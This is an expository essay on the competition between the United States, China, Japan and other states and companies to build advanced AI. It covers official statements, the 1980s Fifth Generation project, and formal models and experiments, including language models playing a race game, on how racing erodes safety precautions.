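# The race for advanced AI among companies and states, and whether the leader would use its lead responsibly

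## Who is competing, and in what sense it is a race

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build, sell and use the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The United States and China have been the main contestants since the mid-2010s, and in both countries a handful of companies build nearly all of these systems. The companies compete for customers, researchers and capital. Their governments expect AI to bring economic and military power, and increasingly treat a company's progress as the nation's own. Japan, India, South Korea and the European Union also run AI programmes, mostly to depend less on American or Chinese systems.

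People worry about this competition for two reasons. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it may release a system before checking it properly, and a developer or state that gets far enough ahead may use its position against rivals or its own citizens. How serious these risks are depends on who is competing and for what, and people disagree about both far more than the word "race" suggests.

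Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for either. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. An American official who claims the lead in superintelligence may therefore mean only a lead in today's AI.

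A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A developer is a company or state project that trains frontier models or comes close to doing so. The leader is the competitor with the most capable system, and those behind it are followers. The lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

Training a frontier model takes computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and that costs money. Kyle Chan's testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), put Microsoft's AI capital spending for 2025 at roughly $80 billion, and the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, planned just over $53 billion across three years. The United States also restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese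 developers are short of hardware as well as money.

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers called its weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, as most leading American companies do, or it can publish them. A model whose weights have been published is said to have open weights. Anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

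Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's skill without the developer having to pay for the research behind it. American companies have accused several Chinese ones of doing this through networks of accounts that hide who is asking. Chan takes the accusations seriously but doubts that distillation explains Chinese progress, because it improves a model only up to a point and because American researchers recognise original work in Chinese laboratories' papers.

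### Companies, states, and states acting through companies

Most of the day-to-day competition is between companies, often from the same country. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) compete in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are among the best-known developers in China. They seek users and revenue both at home and abroad. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Chan's testimony. The American company's chief executive finds the models fast, capable and inexpensive.

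States want economic growth, military strength, influence over technical standards, and freedom from a supplier who might cut them off. They do little of the AI training themselves, but they control conditions that affect it, such as chip exports, building permits, electricity, subsidies, defence contracts and liability law.

They therefore compete largely through companies, which makes it hard to separate competition between states from competition between companies. In June 2026 the US government temporarily ordered Anthropic to suspend global access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. In the interview *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense*, the political scientist Takenaka Harukata described the shock this caused abroad. In China, Huawei has taken the lead in coordinating a network of chip factories and equipment makers, some of them with government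 support, that aims to do without American technology. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, potentially with the Chinese government's awareness, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. If the government was not aware, the episode is a case of companies copying other companies' products.

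Companies also act through states. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, two American suppliers of military software, cited China to press for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion, and both companies won lucrative contracts. Such warnings may be true even when they are profitable, but legislators hear about the race largely from people who sell equipment for it. A laboratory that wants fewer rules because it fears an American competitor can also claim that the purpose is to beat China.

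### What the United States says it wants

The fullest statement of the American aim is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction as advisers to Trump, wrote that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it as it won the space race. They wrote that whoever "has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. To win, they proposed removing regulation, building data centres and the power supply for them, and persuading allies to build on American technology. The plan's official web page also includes the aim of stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

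Later presidential orders kept the wording. In the order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, Trump said America was "in a race for global technology dominance" (reprinted in Ballotpedia, 2025). In another, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credited the country's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with rules, but conceded that advanced AI raises new national security questions.

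Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that the American defence budget would be no help if China pulled away in AI. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he went before a House committee the following week, where he called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal", defended the restrictions on chips, and said it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology. But FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he also told the committee developers should remain liable for what they build, because liability is the best guarantee of safety. He also called for more American open models to counter Chinese ones.

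On 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026). The task force has no laboratory of its own. Its job, in Trump's words, is to coordinate the federal government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and gave the group 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter covers whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, and the consequences of too much regulation. Clayton's summary, which Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* takes from the Wall Street Journal, was that "the risk of not being first is high".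 On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen chaired by Xi Jinping, Trump said that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence, that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that his government would not allow any global regulation to control or stifle it (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

Winning means several things in these statements. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio define it as having the largest ecosystem, Bessent as preventing China from pulling away, Clayton as being first, and Trump as staying ahead. Only Clayton's definition has anything like an endpoint, and he did not say what it was.

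### What China says it wants

The Chinese programme with the widest reach is the "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes the use of AI. Chan lists its fields as manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for uptake: use of AI devices and agents is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council had stated an ambition to lead in its 2017 plan for a "new generation" of AI, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but that plan predates the current argument about AGI.

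Xi presents China as the party of cooperation. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country", offered developing countries help building their own capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. At a later summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed a shared open-source community for AI. The Daily Jagran interpreted this as an attempt to give poorer countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. If so, the proposal is competitive as well as generous, because users who build on Qwen or Kimi become part of a Chinese ecosystem, and the White House plan treats ecosystem size as the prize in the race.

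Chinese state media reacted with suspicion when Americans began to talk of slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and American officials replied that a moratorium would give China the advantage. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw no difference between the two camps because, in their view, both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Another expert, Zhou Mi, accused Americans of assuming that other countries would treat the United States as it would treat them. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for open and inclusive development of AI and warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

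The Global Times's suspicion of Amodei's proposal has some basis, even though the paper is a propaganda outlet and picks experts who fit its line. Amodei coupled the slowdown with tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in order "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". A Chinese official who read only that sentence would be unlikely to see the essay as conciliatory.

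### Japan and other states

Japan aims to become a leading AI nation behind the United States and China. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), a report of 25 November, the government will declare this aim in the coming revision of its three main national security documents. The outline calls for less reliance on foreign AI, heavy investment in automated driving and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines in the real world), and a technological advantage that would make Japan indispensable to others.

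Japan is also paying for its own model. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) puts the reported investment at around US$6 billion and names the builder as Noetra, a consortium. The government also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots working in more than a dozen sectors by 2040. The $6 billion is a serious sum, but it is less than a tenth of what Microsoft spent on AI in one year.

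Taira Masaaki, a former minister for digital transformation who helped write the ruling party's AI white paper of May 2026, thinks Japan should avoid competing head-to-head with models like Google's Gemini. He says Japanese companies would have "almost no chance of winning". A purely Japanese system, he told Takenaka, would need Japanese processors, the rare metals and rare earths that go into them, data centres, cloud services, foundation models (the large general models on which others build) and applications, and a foreign supplier would still control some part of that chain. He would rather put public and private money into models that turn images and language into physical actions for robots, drones and cars, and into specialised models for fields such as medicine that learn from sensor data not available on the internet. For defence, however, he wants an almost fully domestic system,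 even if some of its specifications are less advanced.

Taira's reason is Japan's dependence on American models. He observed that if a blockade closed the Strait of Hormuz, oil-importing countries could live on their stocks for months, but if Washington orders a model offline, access stops at once. This gives Japan a motive for building AI that has little to do with overtaking anybody. A homegrown model can be worth having as insurance even if it never matches Gemini, so the Noetra model and Taira's warning can belong to the same policy.

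Other states mostly resemble Japan but have less money. India is among the world's largest users of AI but struggles to get access to the most powerful models. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees (then about $1.25 billion) for computing capacity, data, start-ups and training, and it prefers flexible rules to uniform international ones. South Korea under President Lee Jae-myung has said it aims to become one of the top three AI powers and has sponsored several domestic consortia to build models. This puts it in direct competition with Japan for third place. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise 200 billion euros of public and private investment. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has no developer near the frontier.

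### Whether "race" is the right word

A race, in the ordinary sense, has a shared goal, a prize for whoever reaches it first, and runners who intend to win. Competition can be fierce without any of these. Restaurants on the same street compete for decades without anyone asking which of them has won. The difference matters for restraint because a runner who stops to tie a shoelace loses the race, while a restaurant that closes for a week to fix its kitchen loses only a week's income.

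The leading American companies share a goal, AGI, which they openly pursue, and some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk of it too. The case that the two governments share this goal is weaker. Chan told Congress that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI", and that they want a general-purpose technology to speed up the rest of the economy. He sees China running several races of its own, over efficiency, adoption, robots and self-sufficiency in chips. China's spending and products support his view to a fair degree. Embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) is a priority of the latest five-year plan and a target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese developers publish their models' weights so that others will use them, and Chinese models have overtaken American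 ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

Some of this strategy comes from necessity. Chinese laboratories work on efficiency because they cannot buy enough chips, as Chan himself says, and a developer that cannot win on capability has good reason to compete on price. We cannot tell from their current behaviour what they would do if they had enough chips.

The United States also wants to spread the use of AI. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that America must lead in applying AI as well as in building it, and their plan identifies slow uptake in large organisations as the main bottleneck. An article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika summarised in Russian, argues that the United States is well ahead in adoption. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for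 business software is about ten times the size. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek found they had no information systems to supply it with data. So the two governments share a more ordinary goal than AGI, which is to get their own technology into as many factories, offices and foreign countries as possible.

The benefit of being first is less clear there. Standards and user habits favour widely used models, and a model can become widely used without being first, as the Qwen models did when they displaced Meta's Llama as the most popular open family. In military and scientific matters, being early helps for a while. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) describes a short window between an AI-driven discovery and its spread to rivals, and warns that Washington gains nothing durable unless it turns discoveries into working capabilities inside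 that window. Distillation and open weights shorten the window further. All this would change if a small lead could compound, for instance because the leader's AI did the research for the next AI faster than any follower could copy it. Bessent's remark that there is no day after tomorrow makes sense only on some such assumption, which he did not argue for.

American officials say they intend to win the race, while Japanese officials say they do not. China's case is mixed. On semiconductors it runs what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, and in its latest five-year plan it promises "extraordinary measures" to break through export controls. This determined national effort has the specific aim of being able to do without American chips, and a country can want that for the same reason Taira wants a Japanese defence system.

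The word "race" fits the American companies best, because they share a goal, believe that reaching it early brings a reward, and intend to beat each other. The United States and China compete for markets, chips and military strength. The American side also says there is a race to AGI, but the Chinese government does not appear to have joined it, judging by the aims it has published.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

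Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued for years that the distinction matters. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave separated the dangers of an actual AI race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of talking as if there were one. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build superintelligence, and that American insistence that it was could cause China to start. Officials in one country might announce that the other is racing and must not win, then cut rules at home and cut off supplies abroad. Officials in the other country might conclude from the restrictions and the talk of dominance that something decisive is at stake, and start a crash programme, which would give the first country the evidence it had lacked.

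Part of this has already happened with chips. China had ambitious plans for its semiconductor industry from 2014, but in Chan's account it greatly accelerated the effort after two rounds of American restrictions, the first under the first Trump administration and the second in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers held nearly 41 per cent. This shift was an effect of the American restrictions, and talk of a race might have done much less on its own, but that talk justified the restrictions at home.

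Talk of a race may also do harm by closing off alternatives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, argues that framing AI as a competition makes cooperation with China unthinkable to many in American industry and government, at a time when Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, attributes the problem to anxiety. She asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations kept showing Chinese models months behind, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they mistook ambitions for achievements and generalized from single examples, treating any Chinese success in power stations or robots as evidence about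 frontier models. If she is right, a larger measured lead would not ease the anxiety, because the measured lead did not cause it.

But intentions can be hidden, and they can change. The space race, to which the White House plan compares the AI race, is an example of hidden intentions. During the 1960s the Soviet Union had a secret programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. After the Americans got there first, Soviet spokesmen maintained that their country had never been in that race, and the truth came out only in 1989. With China, a change of intentions is the more likely worry. The chips, power supply and trained engineers that serve AI Plus would serve an AGI programme equally well, and China already has companies that want AGI. Its leadership might revise its priorities within months if it saw American AI systems take over more and more research, so policy has to allow for such a change.

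I don't think this reply is mistaken, but it proves less than the people who use it tend to want. It shows that China might race, not that acting as though China already does is the cautious choice. The United States may lose a lead that turns out to matter if it wrongly assumes there is no race, but if it wrongly assumes there is one, it may rush dangerous systems into use and provoke the rival it feared. Someone who, like Bessent, treats losing the lead as the end of everything will accept almost any amount of the second risk, and justifying that requires an argument about how decisive a lead would be. The secrecy point also applies to both countries, since Chinese planners can't discern American intentions any better than American planners can discern theirs, and the American statements they can read are about dominance.

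### The Fifth Generation project

One fairly clean test of what a declared race in AI does came in the 1980s, when Japan was the country others feared. In October 1981, Japanese officials and engineers presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which many foreigners credited with Japan's industrial rise, funded the plan. In 1982, an institute called ICOT opened under the engineer Kazuhiro Fuchi to carry it out with the large electronics companies.

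The machines were supposed to reason by drawing logical conclusions from stores of facts, using many processors at once, whereas existing computers carried out arithmetic one step at a time. The planners aimed for 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, when the machines of the day could perform roughly tens of thousands. Programs running on this hardware would converse in ordinary language, give expert advice and translate documents.

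People abroad saw the plan as a bid to dominate the whole computer industry. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of programs that imitate expert judgement, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that they could lose their lead in computing and called for a national response. The United States responded in several ways. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme that year and spent about a billion dollars over the next decade on goals that included a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. American computer and chip companies pooled research in a Texas consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, led by Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and intelligence official. Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to reduce the legal risk of such joint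 ventures. Britain started the Alvey programme, worth some £350 million over five years, of which the government paid a little more than half.

Most of these efforts had sponsors who wanted something of the kind already. The threat from Tokyo got them the money.

ICOT delivered much of the hardware, including parallel machines with hundreds of processors, along with a programming language and operating system for them. Hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines. Ordinary workstations had meanwhile become fast and cheap, and handwritten logical rules proved a poor way to give computers language or common sense. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that the Japanese government, after spending more than $400 million, was willing to give the software away to anyone who asked, including foreigners. The American and British responses came little closer to their announced goals.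 DARPA's funding advanced parallel computing but produced no thinking machines. The Alvey programme brought British universities and companies closer together but did not restore Britain's computer industry.

Japan's public announcement about a technology that did not yet work led two other states to spend considerably more than Japan did, and one of them to change its law. Ó hÉigeartaigh's mechanism is real, at least to that extent. It worked without anyone misreading Japan's intentions, because Japan meant what it said. Foreigners misjudged the technology, and so also the prize, because that line of research offered nothing to win.

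The 1980s scare over Japan's Fifth Generation computer project faded once governments lost interest, and the haste of those years cost mostly money. The present race differs because the AI systems of 2026 work and sell, and private companies pay for most of them. It would probably continue even if the US or Chinese government lost interest.

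## How competition lowers safety: the formal models and the experiments

Economists have modelled races for patents and markets since the 1970s. A firm that hurries in such a race may waste money, mostly its own, but a developer that hurries to build AGI might finish first with a system that harms everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a short model to examine how much danger competition adds and what makes it worse. Many researchers who later modelled the AI race extended this model or disputed it.

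### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability, c, which sums up its talent, money and equipment. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

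A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins as long as the system is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

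Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability exactly, and the stronger one is ahead by D. The follower can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, and the difference has to be more than D. If the leader's safety is s, the follower must go just below s − D, and winning is then worth about s − D to it. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's system works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower. So cutting corners pays the follower when

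s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader's expected payoff is s, so it wants s to be as high as possible. But if s is above D/e, the follower will overtake the leader. The leader therefore sets s at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is more than 1.

If the lead is D = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by lowering its own safety to 0.2, but winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If e = 1 and the lead is the same, the leader's safety can be only 0.3, and its system causes a disaster seven times in ten.

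The follower never overtakes the leader, but the leader gives up precautions to keep it from trying. This creates the danger, and it can leave both teams worse off. If the follower could promise not to take advantage of the leader's caution, the leader could be fully safe, and at e = 0.6 both payoffs would double, from 0.5 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the follower. At e = 1 the follower gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to make such a promise.

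### How knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. If µ and e are both 1, the winner's safety equals D. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so D averages 1/3 and the average risk of disaster is 2/3.

If neither team knows any capability, not even its own, both are in the same position and choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x, and winning is worth s more to it than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those races the cut adds x to the risk of disaster. The team has no reason to cut further when the gain, x × s, equals the loss, x/2. Both teams therefore settle at s = 1/2, and the average risk of disaster is 1/2.

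These results agree with the paper's general formulas. If µ is no larger than e, the average risk for n teams is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when the teams have full information and 1 − µ/(en) when they have none. With five teams instead of two, these risks rise to 83 and 80 per cent respectively.

Ignorance is safer here because an ignorant team has to choose one level of precaution for every race it might be in. Cutting corners improves its chances only slightly, and it accepts the added risk even in races it was going to win anyway. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut would bring certain victory, so a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut first. Knowledge makes the race safer when the gap is wide, and at D = 0.9 an informed leader takes nearly every precaution. But close races are more common when capabilities are random. The gap is below 1/2 in three races out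 of four, and in all of those races the informed winner is less safe than the ignorant one.

Armstrong and colleagues sum up the result as a rule: the more the teams know, the greater the danger. Their own formulas are less tidy. They also consider a middle case, in which each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. For two teams the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
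|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A larger µ means capability counts for more and corner-cutting for less. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but at low enmity, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test each other's released models, though they have reasons to hide what they have not released. The last two columns are the realistic cases for them, and which is safer depends on e and µ.

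The result also depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, drops this assumption, so a small advantage raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The more a small advantage raises that chance, the more dangerous the race usually is. States that discover they are close together race harder, while states that discover a wide gap can relax, so whether openness is dangerous depends on what it is likely to reveal. These findings concern information about capability, not safety. A team that could also see its rival's precautions might be able to match them.

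### When regulation and safer technology help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures, which take time and money, or skips them and moves v times as fast. Developers earn something from each round's products, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that skips procedures may lose everything in a setback. The probability of this grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped them, reaching p if it always did. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium, and Han and colleagues work out which behaviour becomes common.

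If the finish is near, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two reckless developers finish v times sooner than two careful ones, but they lose their winnings to a setback with probability p. Both are therefore better off being careful when p is above 1 − 1/v. But carefulness spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v), because a careful developer that meets a reckless one gets none of the final prize. If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. In the range between them, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, everyone would gain if everyone were careful, but recklessness spreads, so regulation helps. When p is above 0.78, developers are careful without regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when p is below 0.33, because developers then gain more from speed than they lose in setbacks.

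That last conclusion depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff. A setback in the main model hurts only the developer that took the risk, and the thresholds stay the same if competitors share the damage. A one-in-three chance of ruining one's own project may be a reasonable business risk, but it is not reasonable to impose the same chance of ruin on people who have no part in the race. If they could be hurt, regulation should start well below 0.33.

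If the finish is far away, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, so careful behaviour becomes common without regulation. Where the risk is low, Han and colleagues find too much of it. More competitors widen the dilemma zone in both kinds of race. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found much less recklessness when a few developers compete against many others and most compete against only a few. The AI industry is uneven in roughly this way, but they simulated at least 100 developers, and the frontier has about ten.

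Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that better safety technology does not always lower the overall risk, because competitors may respond by racing harder. They used a different model, but a small change to the Armstrong model shows how this can happen. In the earlier case of D = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the leader's system is safe with probability 0.5. Suppose researchers invent a technique that removes a tenth of the danger from any system, however hastily a team built it. Skipping precautions is now less dangerous for the follower, so overtaking becomes more tempting, and the leader has to cut its own precautions further to stay ahead. The leader's system ends up safe with probability 0.45. The technique would have to remove about 29 per cent of the danger to make the race safer than it was without it.

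If researchers halved the amount by which precautions slow development, the leader in the same example could take every precaution and still win. A developer or government that funds safety research during a race should therefore ask whether the research would reduce the delay that precautions cause or only make rushing less dangerous.

### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors may not hold back even if they all believe that a failure would ruin them. In Tan's model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI, and a failure ruins both, whoever deployed it.

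Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying it costs 10 and carries a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. The player that deploys can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, which is −130. The other can expect −200. Each player therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose 70 more if the rival deploys instead. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 10,000, the two figures become −1,930 and −2,000. The difference is still 70, because each player's expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whoever deploys.

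Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because deploying becomes a loss in more cases while the reason for going first stays the same. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

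A player that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that the rival's system would have a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe and its own a 20% chance. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, going second is now worth −300, and going first is better by 170. Here the size of the catastrophe does matter, but a larger one strengthens the case for racing. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each of whom has presented his company as a safeguard against worse developers.

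The cancellation depends on the premise that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both can wait, then with the original numbers each gets 0 by doing so, and a player that deployed alone would get −130, so neither has a reason to deploy as long as it expects the other to wait. In a 2025 model that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that restraint by both sides becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers) exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started to race, and that once they have, each must assume the other will accelerate.

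That may be true of the present competitors, but the algebra cannot prove it. The same payoffs can lead to restraint or a race, depending on which the players expect from each other. Tan has shown that fear of a shared catastrophe is not enough to stop a race, but not that such fear is useless.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one,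 so nobody knew which round would be the last.

The company that had gone further won a prize of 100, or half of that in a tie. A winner could then lose everything it had earned. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a winner that had always chosen Unsafe had a one in ten chance of keeping the prize.

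Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People whose maximum risk was 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as people whose maximum was 60 per cent. The players' taste for gambling, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for something that did predict Unsafe choices. The strongest predictor was the rival's previous move. If the two companies were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

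The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

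Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without one. Players also endangered only themselves, for small sums of money, whereas the models of Armstrong and Tan concern disasters that ruin everybody. The experiment does support the idea that corner-cutting spreads from one competitor to the next. But the researchers found this pattern only after looking at the results, and they do not claim that one player's Unsafe choice caused the other's, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

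### The same game with language models

Developers increasingly use AI systems to help them make decisions, so it matters how those systems behave in a race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game. The study involved no new human players, and it is not an independent check on the work of Fernández Domingos and Han, who are among its co-authors.

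Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human rate, at 54 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

Players with similar averages can behave quite differently. Pham and colleagues found that the best predictor of what people would do was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest. People responded to risk much less sharply than Claude Opus 5 did, and also less sharply than predicted by the evolutionary model that accompanies the human experiment, in which raising the maximum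 risk from 60 to 90 per cent reduces Unsafe choices from 98 per cent to 2 per cent.

A language model can make legal moves in a game without working out their effects. Pham and colleagues tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model that was not part of their main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move had changed the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. They report no such test for the seven models in the main comparison. Some of these are far more capable, but their moves may still reflect the wording of the game as much as any strategy.

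Pham and colleagues also varied the wording, describing the head of the company in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So we cannot infer from these percentages whether a company that consulted such a model would be more or less careful, because the advice might depend mainly on how the company described itself.

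### Simulation games

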